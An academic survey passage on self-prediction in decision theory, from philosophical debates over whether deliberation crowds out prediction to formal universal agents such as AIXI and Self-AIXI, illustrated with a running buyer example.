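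Jacob Ross objects that securitism can imply that an agent ought to do something and later imply that she ought not to. Sally is a decent person whom kidnappers will corrupt, and the best she can secure today is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two. Securitism implies today that she ought to kill one person in five years. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain, and securitism will then imply that she ought to kill nobody. Ross's own principle forbids the killing throughout. Michael McKinsey instead ranks obligations. On his view, Procrastinate's primary obligation is to accept and write, and if he is not going to do that, he has a secondary obligation to decline.

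Most of this literature assumes there is a fact about what Procrastinate would freely do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for those who think free choice requires an open future, and claims advantages over both older views.

### Whether self-prediction evades responsibility

Some philosophers think there is something wrong with predicting one's own free choices at all. Stephen White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* discusses an argument from Berislav Marušić's 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. Suppose you could ring your mother on Mother's Day, but you expect you would end up saying something cruel, so you send an email instead. According to Marušić, you have tried to predict what you will do when you should be deciding what to do, and have treated your conduct as though it were not up to you.

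White rejects most of this. If you think a resolution to be kind would not survive the phone call, you are denying that you can settle the matter now, without denying that you will be responsible for what you say. It is a defect in you that your resolutions don't last, but you would not cure it by ignoring it.

Marušić also argues that anyone who lets such predictions count will measure the strength of a reason for acting by its power to make her act. White replies with the example of a criminal outside a police station who, if he goes in, will probably walk out again without confessing. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. His forecast affects the odds that he will confess, but how good those odds must be to justify going in depends on how much confessing matters.

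White does not accept that an agent should just maximise expected value using her forecasts. A friend has told Pierre a secret, expecting him to keep it. Pierre thinks he will almost certainly let it out eventually, so he tells it now, when it will get a laugh. A dieter who expects to give up within days eats an extra-cheese pizza today. If their forecasts are right, they may lose nothing by giving in early, but they are using their own weakness as an excuse.

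White's explanation compares the best course, the second-best course, and the failure that would result from attempting the best. A reason can support the second-best course only if it would not conflict with following the best one. You send the email to spare your mother's feelings, which a kind phone call would also have done, so that reason can support sending the email. Pierre's desire for a laugh cannot support his second-best course, because he could not get the laugh while keeping the secret.

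The rule can change the answer in Procrastinate's case. Suppose declining is worth 4, with 3 coming from the student's second-rate job and 1 from Procrastinate's avoiding a dull meeting he would have to attend if he accepted. The best course includes the meeting, so White would not let him count the 1 for avoiding it. Under White's rule, he should then accept if his chance of writing is above 0.3, whereas the expected-value rule requires a chance above 0.4.

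White is less sure about Patty, who is quitting smoking but keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably relapse and cigarettes are expensive. Saving ten dollars does not conflict with quitting, so the rule permits her reasoning. White suggests that an agent should perhaps discount the cost of failure when an act, such as throwing the packet away, would help her succeed. He admits that expected value might explain the case without a further rule, since even a slightly better chance of quitting could be worth far more than ten dollars.

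### Resolving to do what one may well not do

Patty also has to decide what to believe about herself. Marušić (2012) points out in *Belief and Difficult Action* that most people who give up smoking need several attempts, and that someone with no special advantages has no grounds for thinking she will do better. If she believes she will never smoke again, she believes against the evidence. If she doesn't believe it, Marušić argues, her decision to quit isn't serious, because she has not settled what she will do.

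Marušić considers several solutions. The smoker could decide only to try, but if trying means resisting cigarettes when she badly wants one, it is also difficult, and if it means less than that, she has decided on very little. She could adopt a degree of belief that fits the evidence, such as 0.66. But someone who is 0.66 confident that a friend's train will be on time cannot sincerely say that it will be, and Marušić thinks that a sincere promise or a serious decision requires at least as much confidence as saying so does. Others, including Michael Bratman, deny that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, which would let her keep her resolution without changing her estimate of her chances. Marušić rejects this too, and concludes that if it is rational to decide on something difficult, one should believe that one will do it, even against the evidence.

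Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, develop this answer with the example of a runner who wants to enter a marathon. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place through the entry lottery and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running. Although a bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, Marušić and Schwenkler argue that she should treat the two uncertainties differently. She can decide to run on condition that she gets a place, but she cannot sensibly decide to run on condition that she runs. An injury on the day would give her a reason to stay at home, but not feeling like running would not. Her belief that she will run comes from her decision, so it need not be based on the evidence in the way a belief about the lottery must be. They do not claim that she knows she will run, since the 20 per cent chance of failure rules that out.

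They also want the runner to take the difficulty seriously, for instance by joining a training group. But their own example shows how hard this is without a forecast. She can train alone, join a group, or join a group and hire an expensive trainer. They suppose that the best option by calculation is to join the group without hiring the trainer, because the trainer would not improve her chances enough to justify the cost. They object that the calculation consists of predictions about her own acts, but they offer no other way to compare the trainer's price with the benefit.

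The buyer who chose correctly on 12 of 20 occasions is in a similar position if her mistakes were failures of resolve. On Marušić and Schwenkler's view, once she has seriously decided to choose correctly tomorrow, she may believe that she will. If she sets $q=1$ on that basis and waits, but still chooses correctly only 60 per cent of the time, she averages 9, whereas buying now would have given her 10. She could improve her chances by paying a friend to hold her to her decision, but to know how much to pay, she needs to estimate how often she would fail without the friend.

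## Learning to predict one's own actions from experience

The buyer can also predict her later choice from her past behaviour, as she would predict a neighbour's. She lists some hypotheses about how she behaves, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights as she sees what she does. Whether her resolutions bind her or her preferences last affects the prediction only to the extent that it shows in her past actions.

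Suppose she considers only two hypotheses: that she always chooses correctly after waiting, and that she chooses correctly half the time. If $w$ is the weight she gives to the first, her forecast is $q=w+\tfrac12(1-w)$. With $w=1/4$, $q$ is 0.625 and waiting is worth 11.25, so she waits. If she then chooses correctly, $w$ rises to 0.4 and $q$ to 0.7, because a correct choice is twice as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A mistake would reduce $w$ to 0 and $q$ to 0.5.

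Theorists have studied this method in a very general form, for agents that start out knowing almost nothing about the world. No computer could run these agents exactly, but theorems about them show what an agent with unlimited computing power could achieve by learning about itself, and how it could still fail.

### AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, learns about the world in this way but not about itself. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, where an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history of acts and percepts. Each environment $\nu$ starts with a weight, which is usually larger for simpler environments. AIXI predicts the next percept with a weighted mixture:

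$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the current weight of environment $\nu$. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, and divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Environments that predict well therefore gain weight.

To choose an act, AIXI searches through every possible continuation. For each act $a$, it calculates $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$, the discounted reward it expects after $a$ if all its later acts are optimal, and it chooses the act with the highest value. As Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." AIXI searches for the best later acts instead of forecasting what it will actually do.

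Wyeth illustrates the drawback with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly.

AIXI cannot correct this by looking for itself among its hypotheses, because it is not one of them. Its choices depend on a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing anything, and no program can complete that sum. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as harder to compute than any environment it considers. Adding AIXI to its hypotheses would not help much, because the best agent for the larger set would usually be harder still to compute.

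Even as an outside observer, AIXI is optimal only in a limited sense. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But neither AIXI nor any other universal agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. If a single early act can rule out all later reward, an agent may take that act before learning its effect.

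### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace AIXI's search with a prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Each policy $\pi$ is a hypothesis about how the agent itself behaves, with weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$. The mixture $\zeta$ is the agent's self-model. At each step, the agent does the following:

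1. It updates the weights of the policies according to how well each predicted its last act, and the weights of the environments according to how well each predicted the last percept.
2. For each act now available, it works out the reward to expect if it takes that act and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts, in a world that behaves as $\xi$ predicts.
3. It takes the act with the highest expected reward, and adds the act and the resulting percept to its history.

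The value it calculates for each act is

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ and then following $\pi$ in the environment $\nu$. In the general formula for expected utility, $\zeta$ supplies the self-prediction $P(b\mid a,e)$ and $\xi$ supplies the probabilities of the percepts. The agent optimises only its current act.

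The agent can still improve over time. By its own estimate, the best act is worth at least as much as the average of the acts that $\zeta$ predicted, so the agent does at least as well as it expected to. The self-model then learns from that act, and later forecasts reflect the improvement. Catt and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that search for good moves and train a network to predict the moves they find. The network stores the results of the search, whereas an agent that only plans has to start again after every observation.

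A buyer who follows Self-AIXI's rule will always choose correctly after waiting, because by then she knows which case holds and has no further choices to predict. Her true $q$ is therefore 1 from the start, but her self-model has to learn this. If she begins with $w=1/4$, five correct choices raise $w$ to 0.91 and her estimate of $q$ to 0.96.

Catt and colleagues also tested a simple, computable version of Self-AIXI against a computable version of AIXI in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

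### A grain of truth about oneself

The buyer's self-model improves because one of her two hypotheses is true. Suppose a different buyer starts with the same hypotheses but chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, so that waiting is worth 36 to her. Her first mistake rules out the hypothesis that she is always correct. She then believes that she chooses correctly only half the time, so she buys at once from then on. No amount of evidence could lead her to the true figure, because she never considered anything between the two hypotheses.

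An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if its prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. A mixture that gives the true hypothesis weight $w$ assigns every possible history at least $w$ times its true probability. For the buyer who is always correct and starts with $w=1/4$, the mixture's probability for $n$ correct choices in a row is $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$, which never falls below 1/4. If she kept setting $q$ at 0.9 however often she was right, that probability would shrink towards zero, so her forecasts have to approach 1. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, more generally, the mixture's forecasts converge with probability 1 to those of the true hypothesis along the history that actually happens.

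Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the condition in 1993 to study players who learn one another's strategies in a repeated game. Each player's best strategy depends on what she expects the others to do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, and several impossibility results followed.

Self-AIXI has the same difficulty on its own. Its policy depends on the mixture $\zeta$, which depends on the class of policies the agent considers, and that class has to contain Self-AIXI's policy. The class of all computable policies doesn't meet this condition, because Self-AIXI's policy is not computable. Catt and colleagues assume that the condition holds and leave finding a class that meets it to later work.

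One suggestion is that Self-AIXI's own policy might be added to the class of policies it uses to predict its actions, with the weights rescaled. This approach works for a mixture of environments, because adding the mixture to its own components doesn't change its predictions. But Self-AIXI's policy is not a mixture of that kind, so adding it to the class changes the self-model. That can change the best action, in which case the agent no longer follows the policy that was added.

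### Reflective oracles

A program that can consult a prediction of its own output can make that prediction wrong. For example, it could look up whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the other, so no definite answer would be correct. Arguments of this kind show that ordinary programs cannot in general predict programs that can consult those predictions.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a hypothetical device, the reflective oracle, that avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A program can ask it whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some number $p$, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and it can answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. For the contrary program, the oracle answers yes half the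 time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case in which random answers are allowed.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) consider the class of all strategies a program could carry out with such an oracle. The class contains a weighted mixture of these strategies. It also contains the best response to any reasonable set of beliefs about them, because an agent can compare two acts by consulting the oracle and choose at random when they tie. Wyeth and colleagues use this to construct a self-predicting agent whose policy belongs to the class it considers, which answers the question Catt and colleagues left open.

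They also show that an ordinary program can approximate the construction to any accuracy, but the program can never compute how large its remaining error is. The agents also still have unlimited computing power.

A reflective oracle makes an agent's beliefs about itself consistent, but it doesn't ensure that they are good for the agent to have. For example, if a program outputs whichever of 0 or 1 the oracle predicts it will output, either prediction will be correct, even if the program would be much better off with one than the other.

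### Acts the agent never tries

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Besides a grain of truth, the proof relies on an assumption they call being "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall at a given point is the best reward it could get from there minus the reward it would get by going on as its self-model predicts. The assumption limits how much larger this shortfall can be after acts the agent doesn't take than after acts it does. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the shortfall after the worst act must on average be less than 1.11 times the shortfall after the acts the agent takes.

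They thought this plausible except in some exotic cases, but it already fails for the buyer. If she buys, she has no later choice to get wrong, so her shortfall is 0. If she waits when $q$ is 0.6 in her self-model, her shortfall is 36, the difference between the 45 she could get and the 9 she expects.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) treats the convergence as proven and builds an argument about power-seeking on it. A few months later, Wyeth objected that the proof's assumption about untried acts "essentially assumes the conclusion", and gave an example in which it fails. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but it is not certain that it would swim once in the water, because it might choose to sink. It would much rather stay where it is than drown, so it never jumps in and never learns that it would swim. The assumption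 rules this out only by presupposing that the agent already knows it would swim, although it has never tried.

The buyer can get stuck in the same way. Suppose she follows Self-AIXI's rule, so that she would always choose correctly, but starts with $w=0.2$. Then $q$ is 0.6, waiting looks worth 9, and she buys at once. She learns nothing from buying about what she would have done after waiting, so $w$ stays at 0.2 and she buys again next time. She loses 35 on average each time. With $w=0.25$ she would have waited, chosen correctly and become more confident. An explicit self-model therefore doesn't keep her from getting stuck like the buyer with the checklist if she revises it only from her own record.

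If she planned ahead, she would see a reason to wait anyway. At $w=0.2$, waiting once yields only 1 less than buying. With probability 0.6 she would choose correctly, which would raise $w$ to 1/3 and make waiting worth 15 on the next occasion, 5 more than buying. Waiting now would therefore gain her 3 on average on the next occasion alone. But she gets this gain only if she waits again next time, and Self-AIXI counts it only to the extent that the self-model predicts she will. After a long record of immediate purchases, the self-model may predict that she will buy immediately again.

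The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees accurate forecasts only along the history that actually happens. An agent can therefore predict perfectly what it will do in the situations it reaches and still be badly wrong about what it would do in those it avoids.

### Trusting oneself

Wyeth hoped that self-trust, meaning an agent's confidence that it will keep following its own policy, would be enough for it to choose well. He stated a theorem that in a deterministic world, an agent with sufficient self-trust makes close to optimal choices. He later marked the theorem as broken and no longer thinks it is true as stated, because the agent can still undervalue actions it doesn't take.

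The following figures show how this can happen to a buyer who is almost certain of the truth about herself.

| Hypothesis about herself | Weight | Chance that she waits | Chance that she chooses correctly if she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Impulsive | 0.01 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

To value waiting, she works out what to expect given that she waits. A decisive buyer never waits, so if she waits, she must be impulsive, and $q$ is one half. Waiting is then worth 0, and she buys at once. That is what a decisive buyer would do, so her confidence that she is decisive rises to 99.5 per cent. She is right about this too, since she never waits and would choose correctly if she did.

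The result depends on whether she treats waiting as evidence about herself. If she kept her original weights while comparing the two acts, she would put $q$ at 0.995, value waiting at 44.55, and wait. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether an agent comparing acts should treat each act as evidence, and here the evidence is about the agent's own character. Wyeth notes that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Self-AIXI should update its self-model on an act before comparing it with the others, and he thinks they probably meant that it should.

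An agent that plans all its later actions, as AIXI does, has no such doubts and would jump into the water and swim. But it would also keep sending the robot into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off is unavoidable, because an agent that can learn that it malfunctions can also wrongly conclude that it would malfunction.

### Adding random acts

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repairs the convergence result by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the act with the highest predicted value, and with probability $\tau$ it picks one of its $n$ acts uniformly at random. Every act therefore has a probability of at least $\tau/n$, however low its predicted value.

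If the buyer sets $\tau$ at 0.02, she will wait by chance on about one occasion in a hundred. Starting from $w=0.2$, a single correct choice raises $q$ to about 2/3, and from then on she waits deliberately. (She will also make a random mistake after about one wait in a hundred, so her hypotheses have to allow for slips.)

The proof extends the agent's accuracy from the acts it usually takes to those it avoids. A grain of truth makes its forecasts accurate along its actual history. Given suitable percepts, the agent takes any particular sequence of $k$ acts with probability at least $(\tau/n)^k$, so the forecast error for that sequence is at most about $(n/\tau)^k$ times the error along the usual path. Since the usual error shrinks to zero, so does the error for the sequence. Because of discounting, only a limited number of future steps matter much. Kim and Lee conclude that Self-AIXI's expected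 reward eventually stays within a small margin of the best it could get, and that the margin depends on $\tau$. They still require a grain of truth, but not the assumption about untried acts.

The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. With two acts and $\tau=0.02$, the factor is 100 for each step, so a forecast about three successive acts could be a million times less accurate than the agent's usual forecasts. An agent might need an enormous amount of experience before its beliefs about an unfamiliar course of action became reliable.

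Random acts can also do permanent harm. An agent that jumps into the water at random might sink. A guarantee of this type compares the agent with the best it could still do from its present position, so an agent that has lost everything can count as optimal. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly because of an earlier proof that agents meeting certain stronger standards "also die with certainty". However, Kim and Lee point out that AIXI and all other agents that never randomise cannot meet their standard for margins below a quarter of the possible reward.

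Their paper is mainly about another agent, AIQI, which has no model of the world and no separate model of itself. It predicts the total reward that will follow each act directly from the totals that followed similar acts in the past, and it occasionally acts at random. Its predictions are similar to the buyer's stored average from waiting. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI too becomes nearly optimal if its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

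However, AIQI has to learn from its own record. If it learns from another agent's history, it may come to choose whatever would be best for someone who went on behaving like that agent. A buyer who learned the value of waiting from a careless friend's results would undervalue waiting, even if she never made a mistake herself. AIXI can use other agents' histories safely whenever any policy can, because it uses them only to learn about the world and plans its own later actions itself.

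### One distribution over acts and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own acts never change its beliefs about which environment it is in. A more direct way to place an agent inside the world is to predict the whole sequence of acts and percepts with a single distribution. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the idea for an agent they call joint AIXI.

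Joint AIXI uses the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff devised for predicting sequences of symbols. This distribution is a mixture that gives some weight to every hypothesis a program can approximate from below. In Joint AIXI, these hypotheses predict the agent's acts as well as its percepts. Those that predicted its acts gain weight, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world.

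This can affect the buyer even if waiting does not influence which case holds. Suppose she gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In a rising market, buyers wait 20 per cent of the time and the good case has a probability of 0.7. In a falling market, they wait 80 per cent of the time and the good case has a probability of 0.3. The probability of the good case is then 0.38 if she waits and 0.62 if she buys now. With $q=1$, waiting is worth 33 and buying now 31.6, instead of 45 and 10. Her choice counts as evidence about the market, as it should under evidential decision theory if she has no better evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) bases a theory of games on a similar idea, that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

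Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's beliefs can fail in a very simple world, where each act is 0 or 1 and the percept that follows is always a copy of the act. For some sequences of acts, the universal distribution never reliably assigns a high probability to the next percept being a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts shrinks towards zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this because it takes the acts as given and predicts only the percepts, so the probability it gives to the series never falls below its initial weight on the copying rule.

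The usual guarantee requires the whole sequence to come from one of the agent's hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to joint AIXI. The percepts in this world follow a simple rule, but the agent chooses its acts by a procedure that is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible sequence of acts. They show that joint AIXI's beliefs can fail on such a sequence, but they don't know whether the agent would ever produce one.

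Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one solves part of the problem. Some programs stop producing symbols, so the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. If it gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0, rescaling changes these to 2/3 and 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after this change, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

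A reflective oracle removes the difficulty, because the agent's actions then come from a policy within the class it considers. Wyeth combines such an oracle with a single distribution over actions and percepts, and has the agent optimise one action at a time, as Self-AIXI does. With the oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the agent starts with one joint distribution or with separate ones for itself and the world. Under either choice, every history has at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has under the other, so evidence can overcome the difference. A robot with such beliefs could learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and avoid them.

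Wyeth also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its later decisions. It could still value an act it was going to reject without dividing by zero, because its distribution gives every finite history some probability. But as the probability of the rejected act shrank, the act's value would depend increasingly on whatever unlikely hypotheses still allowed for it, as it did for the buyer who was 99 per cent sure she was decisive. Wyeth leaves open how the agent would then behave.

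## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own choices

The buyer who was almost sure she was decisive assigned a probability to waiting while she was still choosing whether to wait. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because she cannot treat her own choice as something to predict while she is making it, although an observer may say she is 40 per cent likely to wait. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

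If the same were true of later choices, the buyer could not assign a value to $q$, and the formula for the expected utility of a first act would lose its middle factor. So it matters whether each argument for the thesis covers later acts or only the act the agent is choosing now.

### What the thesis denies

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. According to the weak thesis, an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among. According to the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all.

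Philosophers have variously defended the strong thesis on the grounds that such probabilities are incoherent, impossible to measure, or harmless but useless in choosing. Rabinowicz reported Levi and Spohn as arguing that an agent cannot have betting rates for her own options without incoherence. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi replied that he had claimed less. He said an agent can coherently assign probabilities to her options, but they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". In his view, trouble arises only if she also uses them to calculate expected values and the principles of choice are supposed to sometimes rule out something she could do.

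Levi also corrected the weak thesis. An agent can be certain that she will take one of her options. An option can also have a probability of 0 without being impossible, just as the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could fail to approach one half, even though the probability of that is 0. Levi requires only that what the agent is certain of does not rule out any of her options.

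### Betting on one's own act

Decision theorists often measure a belief by the bets a person would accept. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should be willing to pay up to 7 for a bet that pays 10 if it rains, and up to 70 for one that pays 100, because only the ratio of price to payout matters. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails when the bet is on the agent's own act.

Suppose the buyer puts $q$ at 0.6, so that waiting is worth 9 to her and buying now is worth 10. Before she chooses, someone offers her one of these bets that she will wait.

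| Price of the bet | Payment if she waits | Price divided by payment | Value of betting and waiting | Does she accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 14 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 9.5 | No |
| 90 | 95 | 0.95 | 14 | Yes |

She accepts the first bet and refuses the second, although the ratio is the same. Her answers show only that she will wait if waiting brings her more than 1 extra. If they revealed a belief, she would have to think waiting both less than 67 per cent likely, because she refused the second bet, and at least 95 per cent likely, because she accepted the third. A bet on an act the agent is choosing adds a reward to that act, so her response reveals a preference rather than a belief. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same limit in Ramsey's original method of measuring belief.

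Levi's argument uses a bet on the act she prefers. Suppose a bet pays 100 if she buys now. Even if the bet costs 100, she loses nothing, because she can accept it and then buy. Her betting rate for buying is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will buy, and by the weak thesis, waiting is no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to any choice with a best option, so the rule "take the best option" would never exclude anything. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have probabilities for her options.

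Rabinowicz objects that the agent is willing to accept this bet only together with buying. If she has any doubt that she will buy, she should not pay 100 for the bet on its own. Levi answers that she should not have this doubt, because accepting the bet and buying are both under her control. If she has to consider the bet separately from her choice, she is no longer deliberating about what to do.

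Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, disputes a different step. A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself seldom justifies certainty. Even if she is certain of that, she may still need to deliberate because she doesn't yet know which option is best, and she can take several options seriously while she works it out.

Rabinowicz concedes that ordinary bets cannot measure an agent's probability for an act she is choosing, because offering the bet can change how likely the act is. He concludes that her probability can differ from the rate at which she would bet, whereas Levi and Spohn conclude that she should not assign the act a probability. Like Rabinowicz, the causal decision theorist James Joyce says that such probabilities are hard to measure but not incoherent.

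Rabinowicz describes a bet that could in principle measure an agent's probabilities for her own choices. The agent commits to a price and a payment without knowing whether she will buy the bet or sell it. Suppose she gives waiting a probability of 0.4, and the bet pays 10 if she waits. At a price of 4, either side of the bet is worth 0 to her. At a price of 5, buying it is worth −1 and selling it is worth 1. If she judges the commitment by its worse side, she accepts only at a price of 4, which reveals her probability of 0.4. But if she has any idea which side she will get, the commitment gives her a reason to wait or not to wait. And under some rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, she should refuse even at a price of 4. Rabinowicz admits that nobody could expect to learn much from people this way in practice.

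The betting argument may also apply to later acts. If the buyer bets today that she will choose correctly tomorrow, the bet gives her an extra reason to choose correctly, and so changes $q$. Rabinowicz thinks an argument with this consequence proves too much, and suggests a way to limit it. If she will forget the bet as soon as she makes it, and learn of it again only after she has chosen, it can't influence tomorrow's choice. The price she will pay today then measures how likely she thinks she is to choose correctly. This method can't measure the probability of an act she is choosing now, because she has no time to forget the bet.

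### Probabilities with no work to do

Spohn also has a simpler argument. A decision-maker takes the act she likes best, no matter how probable it is, so a theory of choice doesn't need that probability. The general formula supports him on this point, since it values a first act $a$ using the probabilities of what will follow from $a$, but never $P(a)$.

Rabinowicz replies that an unused probability does no harm. Yesterday the buyer may have had good evidence that she would wait today, and she does not lose that evidence when she starts to deliberate. Her probabilities may even help her by letting her spend less time on an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to take. Spohn answered that this turns decision theory into a theory of how people deliberate, and he thinks it is entirely inadequate for that purpose.

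Hájek adds that the probabilities of an agent's acts are connected to many other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he assigns a probability of 0.3 to her worrying, he also assigns 0.3 to his going to Iraq. A defender of the strong thesis must therefore say that he has no probability for his wife's worrying either.

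Beliefs about a predictor can indirectly commit an agent to a probability for her own choice. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem thinks that, whichever act she takes, there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw it, and that, whatever the predictor foresaw, there is a 99 per cent chance that she will do it. These two beliefs are consistent only if she gives taking one box a probability of exactly one half. Rather than allow her to assign that probability, Levi says that such predicaments are not proper decision problems. But an evidential theorist needs only the first belief to calculate the value of each act, so the calculation does not require a probability for the choice.

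The formula uses probabilities for later acts, so they can't be rejected as useless. Spohn considered extending his thesis to them in 1978, but by 1999 he allowed probabilities for future acts and denied them only for present ones. Levi holds that an agent can predict her later choices just as she predicts other people's. In his example, someone at a first stage has probabilities for what she will choose at the second stage, given each of two acts she could take now.

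Because these are conditional probabilities, the buyer can keep her $q$ even under the strong thesis. If $q=0.6$ in both cases, her probability of buying tomorrow is one half if she waits and 0 if she buys today. She conflicts with Levi's view only if she also has an unconditional probability of buying tomorrow, which the formula doesn't require. If that probability were 0.2, for example, she would be committed to a probability of 0.4 for waiting.

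Frederic Schick defends a version of the weak thesis and extends it to future acts, arguing that a person can agonise over them in advance. Rabinowicz answers with a game between two players, Xavier and Yvonne. Xavier can stop, which gives both players 9, or pass to Yvonne. If she stops, both get 0. If she passes back, Xavier makes a last choice between 0 for both and 10 for both. Suppose Xavier is sure that Yvonne will pass back. He should then pass at the start only if he is more than 90 per cent confident that he will choose 10 for both at the end. If he could not predict his own last move, he could not use backward induction to choose his first.

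Levi also concludes that if the buyer chooses a whole plan today, tomorrow's act is part of one of today's options, so she should not give it a probability. If she chooses only today's act, she can predict tomorrow's. He therefore rejects the common assumption that a decision tree is equivalent to a single choice among complete plans.

### When leaning towards an act changes its value

In some problems, the probability of an act is evidence about what the act will cause. An example is Murder Lesion, one of Egan's counterexamples to causal decision theory. You are aiming a gun at King Alfred, whose death would bring a golden age. If you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to have the nerve to shoot but also makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. Of the people in your position, 30 per cent have the lesion. People with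 the lesion shoot 70 per cent of the time, and people without it shoot 10 per cent of the time and never miss.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, works through the case with values of 10 for killing Alfred, −10 for missing and 0 for refraining. If $P(L)$ is the probability that you have the lesion, shooting is worth

$$10\,(1-P(L))-10\,P(L)=10-20P(L)$$

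With $P(L)=0.3$ this is 4, so shooting looks better than refraining. But only 28 per cent of people in your position shoot (0.3 times 0.7, plus 0.7 times 0.1), and three quarters of those who do have the lesion. As you become more confident that you will shoot, you should therefore become more worried that you will miss. Let $s$ be your probability of shooting. If you treat it as evidence in the ordinary way,

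$$P(L)=0.75s+0.125(1-s)$$

where 0.125 is the share of people with the lesion among those who refrain.

| Probability of shooting | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 7.5 |
| 0.28 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −5 |

If you are sure you will shoot, or sure you will refrain, the other act is better. The two acts are equally good only when the probability of shooting is 0.6.

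Egan assumes that causal decision theory requires you to act on the first calculation and shoot, which he thinks is clearly the wrong choice. Joyce replies that the theory determines how you should value the acts given your present beliefs, but that you should not act on those values until your beliefs reflect all the available evidence about what your acts will cause. That evidence includes your current preference for shooting.

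He models the rest of your deliberation with a method from Brian Skyrms, in which you repeatedly raise the probability of any act that looks better than your present prospects. One of Skyrms's rules multiplies each act's probability by its value, then divides by the probability-weighted average value of the acts. The rule requires positive values, so we add 20 to each. Shooting is then worth 24, refraining 20, and the average is 21.12. The probability of shooting rises from 0.28 to about 0.32, which lowers its value on the original scale from 4 to about 3.5. Further steps move the probability towards 0.6, where you have no reason to raise or lower it.

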